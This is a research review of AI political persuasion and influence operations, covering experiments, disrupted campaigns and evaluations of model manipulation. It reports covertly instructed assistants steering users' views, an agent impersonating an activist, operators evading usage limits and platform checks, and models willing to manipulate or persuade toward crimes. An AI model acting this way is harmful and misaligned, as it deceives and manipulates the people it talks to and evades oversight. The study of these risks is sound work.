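A changed opinion has to last until the person acts on it, whereas an action such as a signature or a payment is complete once taken. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their first British experiment and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A conversation in the last days of a campaign would therefore influence votes much more than the same conversation months earlier.

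Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment also lasted a month, but the evidence for this figure is weaker. It comes from finding that the people who changed the most straight after the chat were still further from their starting point at the follow-up. This compares people who reacted differently to the conversation, and their reactions were not randomly assigned. When Lin and colleagues instead compared the randomly assigned groups, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The groups still differed by three points in how many people intended to vote for Harris, but no difference remained for Trump.

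### Comparisons with human persuaders

A persuasive model adds little to what an operator can already do if a person or an advertisement would persuade just as well. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared language models with people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, in which AI and human communicators also had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour.

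Results varied widely across the seven studies behind the average, and chance could not account for about three-quarters of that variation. Many of the studies tested single messages from GPT-3 or GPT-4, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The quality of the human persuaders also varied. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that earlier comparisons took their human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing websites. In one of the seven studies, people had a financial incentive to persuade others during a quiz, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still more persuasive.

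Chen and colleagues compared newer models with professionally made advertisements. An advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents raised support by 13.5 points, while the models raised it by an average of 20.3. When arguing against a higher minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement. The advertisement's figure comes from an earlier experiment because the video failed to load in this one.

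The models had more time to persuade people. A typical chat lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the model, so the comparison does not show that a model is more persuasive per minute. It also leaves out the most obvious human equivalent, a trained canvasser who talks to a voter for as long as the model does.

### Paid attention

Simon's objection that researchers paid their participants applies to all these experiments. In the British experiments, participants could have stopped after two turns without losing their fee, and the average of seven turns suggests that many found the discussion interesting. But they had already agreed to spend time on a study. The effect on a whole population depends on how many people would talk to the agent at all:

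effect on everyone targeted = share who engage × effect on those who engage

If a conversation moves people by ten points but only 2% of the public has one, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. Political conversations with AI are not yet common. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, during a midterm campaign. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

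The advertisement in the immigration experiment also suggests how far effects measured in surveys can exceed those in real campaigns. It moved opinion by 13.5 points among people whom researchers had asked to watch it, yet Vargiu and Nai put the effect of real political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. Part of the gap exists because opinions on a policy are easier to move than votes. Even so, the finding that the models moved opinion about one and a half times as much as the advertisement is probably a better guide to a real campaign than their 20-point effect.

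Warning people beforehand may also make them harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand showed some participants a general warning before exposing them to AI persuasion, and found that it helped protect them.

The same limit applies to beneficial uses. Velez and colleagues cite a November 2026 review, the AI Trials Observatory, in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. But the people with the firmest beliefs might never start such a conversation unless they were paid.

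### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks.

One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or money. The researchers chose the topic because few people have firm views on it and it can easily come up in everyday conversations. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had one openly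 persuasive conversation like those in earlier experiments.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on opinion** | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| **Effect on support for $1,500 a month (yes or no)** | 1 pp (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| **Typical length of the passages naming basic income** | 54 words | 212 words |
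| **Increase in users' sense that it was trying to persuade them** | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

Part of the tenfold difference arose because the assistant rarely mentioned basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among people who did see the assistant's argument, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the overall figure but still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

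Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but may have measured a hidden argument's effect weeks after the user saw it. If the open conversation's effect had faded as fast as GPT-4o's effects did in Britain, it would have fallen from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15 after a month, about twice the effect of the hidden arguments on those who saw them. The third of users whose habits offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded.

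Users of the version with hidden persuasion were slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully might change more minds, but the company would also be easier to catch.

This is the best evidence so far on whether a company could secretly steer the political views of people who use its assistant, and it supports the sceptics. It is less reassuring about commerce, because users give a shopping assistant an opening to influence them when they ask what to buy. The trial also did not test swarms, or agents that contact people first, befriend them or ask them to act. Participants were still paid to hold at least ten conversations a week and knew they might see persuasive content. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but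 dropped it because the first effect was so small, so the trial does not show how long either effect lasted.

### The missing trial

A trial of political agents would have to start with people who had not volunteered to talk to one. Researchers could take names from a public voter register and randomly assign them to receive nothing, an ordinary campaign message, or messages from an AI agent that disclosed it was an AI and could keep up a conversation for several weeks. They would not pay anyone to reply, and they would analyze everyone assigned to each group, including people who ignored every message. The main outcome would be turnout, since American states record who voted. A separate survey some weeks later could measure opinions and vote choice.

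Such a trial would need to be very large. Suppose 5% of voters talk to the agent and the conversation raises turnout among them by ten points. Turnout in the whole group then rises by δ = 0.5 points. If a share p would vote anyway, the number of voters needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

With p at 50% and δ at 0.005, n is about 157,000. That is feasible, since Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to find their participants. A non-partisan agent that encouraged people to vote would also raise fewer ethical objections than one that supported a candidate. Such a trial would not test covert personas, and after the reaction to the Zurich experiment, researchers would struggle to get approval for one that did.

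## What automated political campaigns have achieved so far

Until researchers run such a trial, the best evidence on political agents in real use comes from campaigns that AI developers, platforms and journalists have exposed. These cases provide little evidence about effects on votes, but more about whether automation wins a campaign a real audience or only helps it publish more.

### The Breakout Scale

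Investigators often rate a campaign's spread on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) because outsiders can rarely tell what an operation was trying to achieve or whether it changed anyone's opinion, but they can see where a message travels. Investigators start from the insertion point, the community where the operator first posts the message, and then look for breakouts, in which people outside the operation carry the message somewhere new.

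| Category | How far the operation spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | One community on one platform | 15,000 tweets in a few minutes accusing Polish protesters of being fake, which died out within a couple of hours |
| **Two** | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | A pro-Chinese spam network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that got reactions only from its own accounts |
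| **Three** | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream media reported it |
| **Four** | Mainstream media | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar and the World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| **Five** | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures who repeat the message | WikiLeaks' offer to publish material that Russian hackers had stolen from the US Democratic Party |
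| **Six** | A policy response or other concrete action, or any call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the leak |

A higher category means that a message had more chance to influence people, not that it did. The category also does not measure audience size. A hashtag can stay in Category One even if a government's supporters share it widely among themselves, and any operation that includes a call for violence is in Category Six by definition. Each rating describes a single moment, so an operation's category can rise and later fall.

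### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It did not grade their autonomy, so the table's autonomy column is inferred from the report's descriptions. In that column, "drafting" means that a person requested the work piece by piece, and "fixed pipeline" means that software followed a set routine.

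| Operator | Target | Autonomy | Output | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Russian-speaking operator in Bangui** | The public in the Central African Republic | Drafting | Daily radio scripts and posts, forged government documents | Four |
| **Three Iranian state propaganda bodies** | Iranians and foreign audiences | Drafting | Campaign plans, personas and posts in at least six languages | Three |
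| **Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE)** | The Muslim Brotherhood, UN investigators, European politicians | Drafting, with the same standing instructions in hundreds of sessions | About 300 fake influencer accounts, testimony for the UN | Three |
| **Single operator in Bangladesh** | Rural supporters of the Awami League party | Fixed pipeline | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
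| **LKM Company, France** | Readers on six continents | Fixed pipeline | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 websites | Two |
| **BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey** | Voters in Malaysia's 222 constituencies | Fixed pipeline | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| **Network linked to the MEK** | Iranians at home and abroad | Live conversation | Impersonation of an activist, invented spokespeople | Two |
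| **Single operator in Kenya** | Kenyan users of X | Drafting | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| **Four people supplying Russian state media** | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | Drafting for human editors | Articles, captions and voice-over scripts | None given |

More autonomous campaigns did not receive higher ratings. The only campaign in Category Four was run by an operator who requested each script, while the network whose agent held live conversations was in Category Two. But nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. Anthropic also chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, and stopped several before they could build an audience.

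Some of the ratings look too high. Nimmo's Category Three requires breakouts on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, which makes that operation Category Two by Nimmo's definition. Anthropic rated the UAE operation Category Three because it was active on several platforms, but that is not enough without breakouts. The Category Four rating is open to question because the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the radio station that broadcast the scripts in Bangui. The operation therefore started on the radio and did not have to break out to get there. However, local news outlets did carry some of the material, which supports the rating.

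### Seventy news sites with few readers

LKM Company, the French advertising agency, published a great deal but had very few readers. It registered its domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, then published in about 20 languages, averaging about 127 articles per site. Every request to Claude specified a format, a length and three or four links to other articles, so that software could publish the result directly. Each site had an invented staff and a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts.

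The automation also helped to expose the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. The tone varied to suit each site's supposed region, but the timing suggested a single operator. The network published 318 articles about Congo, and they typically supported the Congolese government. Its Congolese news page had the most shares of any account in the network, although many of the page's followers in its first weeks were fake.

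Most of the articles drew little visible engagement. But likes and shares may not fully measure their effect, because LKM also designed the articles to raise its sites in search rankings. A site that ranks well can attract readers, or supply text to AI developers, long after its posts on X have failed. Anthropic intervened before it was clear whether the search strategy would work.

### A pipeline with little supervision

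The operator in Bangladesh worked alone and had a clearer idea of the audience. The stories had to be simple, "so even village people understand", and the videos were for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. At 15 headlines per batch, Anthropic's count implies at least 100 runs of the program. The operator spread the runs over 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection.

Queuing videos months in advance works for invented scandals, but it meant the pipeline could not keep up with the news. The operator boasted that "no one knows the news is fake", but Anthropic could not find the viewers he or she was describing. Its investigators saw matching videos on several channels and could not identify every channel that had published the material, so the real audience may have been larger than the evidence suggests.

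### An agent that posed as a friend

The MEK-linked network reached fewer people but engaged them much more personally, because its agent impersonated a real activist in conversations with his contacts. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

Each of the network's workspaces had long-term memory files containing approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could keep producing material without someone directing every session. People still ran the campaign, including at least four who worked for official media outlets of the MEK's political wing, and a committee approved content.

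Category Two is a poor guide to the harm this could do. People are more likely to believe a headline from a friend than one from an unknown website. Someone in Iran who discusses politics with a supposed ally may also reveal enough to be in danger if the conversation leaks. Thirty such contacts could matter more than thousands of unread articles, but private messages add little to a rating based on public spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) notes more generally that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but has shown its limits with others.

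This case is the best reason to think that an autonomous agent can achieve something that measures of reach don't capture. One person would have struggled to copy the activist's style and keep up the conversations. However, Anthropic does not report what the contacts came to believe or do.

### Audiences that already existed

The campaigns in Anthropic's report that reached the most real people did so through state media with their own radio frequencies, satellite channels and television viewers. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti published the articles, and other outlets repeated their claims, which made the claims look independently confirmed. An employee of another state outlet used Claude to write captions and scripts for live television,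 and at least one piece went on air.

Even here, the audience for any one item could be small. One Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. Claude let one staff member do more work, but the outlets would have had their audiences without it.

Iran's propaganda during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel reached far more people. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes Lego-style videos mocking President Trump. Their makers, whose customers include the Iranian government, can produce a two-minute video in about a day. Iranian diplomatic accounts also posted AI-generated memes, and an outside analysis found that these accounts received nearly a billion views and 22 million likes in 50 days.

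A billion views may come from far fewer than a billion people, since one person can watch dozens of posts. These were also official accounts, posting during a war that people around the world were following. AI helped make the jokes quickly and well, but the case does not show that agents can find an audience. The security company Recorded Future concludes that AI mostly sped up what Iran could already do.

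Covert accounts can also build a following. In August 2026, Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run by people in Iran who posed as American activists, students and designers. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram meme accounts. Meta judged the reach "moderate" and the engagement "meaningful but limited", which is better than most state-backed campaigns achieve. The operators also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate, but none agreed. They used AI to make some of the memes but seem to have run the accounts themselves.

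Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, has instead favoured volume since late 2024, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Its operators run crude advertisements from fake accounts and don't try to build a following. The campaign went quiet for more than a month in early 2026, then returned in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary's election. Meta says its software typically blocks the advertisements before anyone sees them. The company has an interest in presenting its defences as effective, but an operation that has to keep replacing its accounts will struggle to gain followers.

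Meta told Axios that it now finds AI in almost every influence network it disrupts. So AI alone cannot explain why one network attracts tens of thousands of followers and another attracts none. The Iranian accounts posted memes that some Americans wanted to see, which fits the sceptics' argument that demand limits the spread of propaganda.

Other operators use well-known names and copied work to appear credible. OpenAI disrupted activity that promoted the website of the "International Burke Institute", which claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The operators used AI for the social media posts, but 34 of the 36 website articles that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere.

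### Campaigns in which agents handled every stage

In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns that were more automated than any in Anthropic's report. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the findings. The operators downloaded Chinese AI models and modified them to get past the checks platforms use to verify users. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events.

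US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. People presumably still chose the aims, since the first stage the officials listed was creating accounts. Intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

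The most detailed figures are for IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. Its agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to the agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to attract engagement and, he said, were not very successful.

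Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign and calls it defensive research into how people could misuse AI models. That gives him a reason to play down the results, because a campaign that had swayed many Israelis would be harder to defend as research. But the Times found that the campaigns were generally crude, and the loss of nine in ten accounts is plausible because GoLaxy also struggled to create accounts in bulk without alerting the platforms.

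The effect of these campaigns is almost entirely unknown from the reported findings. The thousands of accounts measure output, but no figures have emerged on how many real people saw the posts or how long the accounts lasted, which we would need to judge the audience. The campaigns do show that agents can do the work of running fake accounts, which people had doubted.

A separate Times investigation of the November 2026 US midterm elections identified hundreds of AI-generated "influencers" on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, according to Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. Alethea contributed several more accounts it had found on YouTube. The influencers looked like ordinary supporters and promoted political messages. Alethea calls such accounts cheap to produce and hard to flag. That would explain why there were so many, but it doesn't show whether voters paid attention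 to them. Running such an account also doesn't require an AI agent, since a person can write the script and upload the video.

### The price of a persuaded voter

If output is nearly free, the value of a political agent depends on what it costs to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated this cost. Their calculation comes down to:

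cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of people reached who change their mind

The researchers began with two survey experiments on more than 10,000 people, in which Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. About five points of that increase remained five weeks later, and the researchers used this smaller figure in their estimates.

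To estimate the cost of conventional campaigning, the researchers used the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements, which campaign professionals put at about $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents per view. People pay less attention to such an advertisement at home than in a survey, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the five-point effect would remain. That gives $0.05/0.0005, or $100 per persuaded voter.

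A chatbot can persuade only people who agree to talk to it, so the researchers considered three ways of finding them. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, then ones that also offered $1 to chat. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. For all three, they assumed that the full five-point survey effect would survive. The last column of the table shows the results if 14% of that effect survives in each case.

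| | Cost per view or conversation | Published cost per persuaded voter | Cost if 14% of the effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YouTube advertisement** | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| **Chatbot, Meta advertisement** | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| **Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1** | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| **Chatbot, Prolific** | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The chatbots' advantage therefore depends on assuming that they keep all of their effect outside a survey while advertisements lose 99% of theirs. When the researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive, the lowest answer was 1% and the median was 14%. The researchers also used the professionals' high price for advertising. Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views would cut the $100 to between $5 and $16, even if advertisements kept only 1% of their effect.

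Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot. Someone who chooses to have a conversation probably pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so assuming that chatbots keep only 14% of their effect, as advertisements do, may underestimate them. But if advertisements keep 14% of their effect, they are cheaper than the chatbots even when the chatbots keep all of theirs.

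Almost the whole cost of the conversations also goes on getting people's attention. In the unpaid Meta campaign, running the model cost about five cents of the $3.68, so a free model would lower the $74 cost of persuading a voter by only $1. A more persuasive model would lower it more. In later experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models moved opinion about one and a half times as much as an advertisement, which suggests the cost might fall to about $49 if strangers were still willing to chat.

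Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 5% of those changed their minds, the campaign would persuade about 0.044% of the people who saw the advertisement. That is close to the 0.05% assumed for YouTube, but far below the median expert's estimate of 0.7% for YouTube. At that rate, showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them. The researchers warn that a university's advertisement may attract more replies than a campaign's would. They also call the persuaded people "votes", but the five-point effect was on support for a policy, and choices between candidates are usually harder to change.

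The estimate covers a chatbot that a campaign advertises openly. A covert agent can avoid advertising costs by replying to people who are already talking about politics, but its operator has to pay for accounts and replace those that platforms ban. Nobody has published a cost per persuaded voter for such an agent. In the first experiment, chatbots that claimed to be human were no more persuasive than those that disclosed that they were AI, which suggests that a false identity adds little once a conversation has begun. A false identity might still help an agent start the conversation, but the experiment could not test this because everyone in it had already agreed to take part.

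### What investigators miss

Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and it cannot follow an operation once the material is published. When an operator runs a downloaded model on private computers, no AI company has a record of the requests. The agents in the Times investigation used downloaded models, so Anthropic could not have found those campaigns in its logs. Operators who want agents to run for months also have good reason to avoid a company that can ban them. Developers' reports are therefore likely to be least complete on the most autonomous campaigns.

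The campaigns that investigators discover may also be the least successful. If 20 out of 100 campaigns found a real audience, and investigators caught half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they would report 40 failures and two successes. The success rate would appear to be about 5% when it was really 20%. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can look more like human users. If he is right, the crude campaigns in the news are the ones whose agents imitated people badly.

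The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because popular accounts attract more scrutiny than accounts nobody follows. Developers also distort the record when they ban an operation early, because a campaign that might have found an audience is then recorded as one that did not.

Operators can fake counts of views and likes, so these counts don't solve the problem. The Turkish company's platform for Malaysia let its users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. An outsider who saw the total could mistake the artificial views for popularity.

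### The data that would settle it

Social media platforms hold most of the missing information. Meta already publishes technical details that help other investigators recognise the networks it removes, but these do not show who saw the posts. For each campaign, a platform would need to release:

- the number of real people who saw its posts, leaving out accounts in the network and other known fakes;
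- the number of accounts the operator opened or bought, and how long each one lasted;
- the evidence on whether people or agents ran the accounts, including any records from AI developers.

Researchers could then compare agent-run and human-run networks on the same platform, in the same country and at the same time. If the agents' networks reached more people only because they had more accounts, their advantage would be scale. Agents would be better at winning an audience if each of their accounts reached more people or lasted longer than a human-run account.

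Platforms could study whether the posts changed opinions by linking exposure records to surveys of users who consented, as researchers did for Russia's 2016 campaign. For stronger evidence, a platform that suspects a network but has not yet decided to remove it could hide the network's posts from a random half of users and survey both halves afterwards. This would not increase anyone's exposure if the platform would otherwise have left the posts visible to everyone.

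This would work for public posts, but much less well for an agent like the one that impersonated the Iranian activist. That agent spoke to a small number of people in private, and asking them what they had believed or done could put them at risk.

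## How the harms are measured and compared

Researchers don't have exposure data from the platforms, so they get their figures on AI manipulation mostly from tests of the models. These tests use similar names for quite different things, and the same model can come first on one test and last on another.

### Capability, tendency and realised harm

Capability is what a model can achieve when it tries to influence someone. Tendency is how often it tries, and by what means. Realised harm is what happened to people as a result. A model might be able to talk one person in fifty out of their savings, yet refuse every request to do so and cause no losses. A much less persuasive model could do more damage if millions of shoppers used it and it misled them whenever doing so could increase a sponsor's sales.

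A model's tendency to deceive or manipulate is hard to measure because it depends on instructions and incentives. Jones and Bergen call a model's deception strategic if the model can give true answers but gives false ones when its instructions or incentives favour them. Testers can look for this pattern without deciding whether a model has intentions. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, varied instructions, incentives and difficulty across 13,590 scenarios in six kinds of task. Instructions and binding incentives had the most influence on how often models manipulated in tasks that rewarded them for misrepresenting what they would do later, while difficulty had the most influence in tasks that rewarded them for misrepresenting a fact.

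Zaman and his co-authors also ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each kind of task. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.055, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A model's good behaviour in a negotiation is therefore hardly any evidence of how it will behave in other kinds of task.

To measure realised harm, investigators have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI. Anthropic calls this difference "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its figures are estimates, because nobody can observe how the same operation would have gone without the AI.

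### Harm in the method and harm in the result

Suppose a sales agent falsely tells a widow that burglars are targeting her street and that the last alarm will sell within the hour. If she ignores the agent, she loses nothing, but it has still tried to bypass her judgement. If she buys the alarm and it turns out to be good value, the agent has manipulated her without leaving her worse off. An honest agent could also harm her without manipulation, by selling her a bad alarm.

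Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, call these process harm and outcome harm in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They point out that the EU's AI Act and voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, such as the significant harm needed for the Act's bans to apply.

They give two reasons for measuring the method as well. Developers can observe how a model behaves before it is released and affects the public, and an attempt to manipulate someone can wrong that person even if it fails. It would also be unethical for experiments to inflict significant harm on participants, so a company that waited for proof of such harm would have to release the model first.

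### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement and rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the others talked to the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave the model a covert goal, such as moving someone's money into a riskier fund. They also told one version to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive people or invent information.

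Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They believed their choices had consequences, but the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, so participants could not come to much harm. The researchers explained this at the end.

To measure the method, the researchers had another model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other. These rates make manipulation look rarer than it would seem to the person in the conversation. If the techniques were scattered at random, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be:

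1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 37%

For the version told to manipulate, it would be 84%. The techniques probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

Using manipulative techniques more than three times as often made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions on policy. Both versions were more effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs and getting people to sign petitions. People moved less towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged a group of people. These are only correlations, since the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. But the results show that counting manipulative messages is a poor way to estimate their effect.

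The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. Part of that gap may come from the supplement cards, which were unusually persuasive and made the model look weaker by comparison. The researchers also found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. They pooled the experimental conditions for these comparisons, so some of the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or change their answers, with or without AI.

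The researchers report effects as odds ratios, which are difficult to convert into harm. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds ratio is about 2 if the share of people signing a petition rises from 1% to 2%, and also if it rises from 50% to 67%. The first increase is one extra signature per hundred people, and the second is 17.

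King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced the study as a way to measure real-world manipulation, but warned that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The experiments tested only conversation, so they provide no evidence about agents that choose their own targets or return to them over several weeks. Google DeepMind planned to study the effect of agentic capabilities next.

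### Tests of willingness

Some kinds of persuasion are too dangerous to test on people, but researchers can measure whether a model attempts them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which a model is instructed to win a simulated user over to a position. The positions range from harmless ones, such as preferring cake to pie, to serious ones, such as joining a terrorist group. Another model judges whether the first model tried to persuade the user, regardless of whether it succeeded.

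The test revealed a gap in safety training, because leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a serious crime but many agreed to persuade somebody else to commit one. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics, which shows that developers can largely remove this behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

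Even for one model, the rate depends on the settings. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the instructions, including one that told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75%. When they let it reason for longer before answering, the rate was about 25%. The other two models' rates stayed close to zero with longer reasoning.

Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a greater tendency to manipulate than earlier models, but said it saw no evidence that the model was more effective at it. Kowal and colleagues dispute this reading. In Google's results, the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were so wide that the increase was not statistically significant. The data do not establish that Gemini 3 Pro is more effective, but they offer little reassurance that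 it isn't, because the experiment could easily miss a doubling.

### Nine tests and seven winners

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran 15 models through nine published tests of persuasion. In one, the model wrote a reason for preferring one debating argument to another. In others, it played a con artist asking for money, or tried to make its partner say a secret word without noticing. Other AI models played the people being persuaded, and software or AI models calculated the scores.

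Seven models came first on at least one test. The average rank correlation between the eight tests that gave reliable scores was 0.25. Most of that agreement came from small models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, which regulators worry about most, the average correlation was zero.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of fair persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It scored zero on the secret-word game because it refused every round, so its score is good evidence of its safeguards but doesn't measure how well it would play.

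Models can also decline indirectly. In a test that told them to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. A simple calculation shows how these figures combine:

score = share of attempts made × success per attempt

If the corrections never misled anyone, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model that always tried and succeeded 63% of the time would score almost twice as high despite being much less persuasive.

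Whether a model's willingness or its ability matters more depends on who controls it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can maintain its safeguards, so willingness is a reasonable guide to what its customers can do. An operator who downloads a model may be able to train the refusals away, and then only its ability matters. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that developers can measure ability separately by testing a model before its final safety training.

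### Why automated graders cannot replace people

Gausen lists five ways to test influence, in rising order of cost and complexity: checking what a model refuses, running conversations with simulated users, having experts attack the model, monitoring real use, and running randomised trials with people. Developers mostly use the first two. Gausen objects that these two methods examine only the model, while influence also depends on who the user is, how long the interaction lasts and where it happens.

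Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether automated grading predicts how conversations with AI affect people. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about subjects such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored every conversation using prompts from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion.

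Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Four AI models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new rating directly. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. On average, they missed by 14 to 17 points out of 100.

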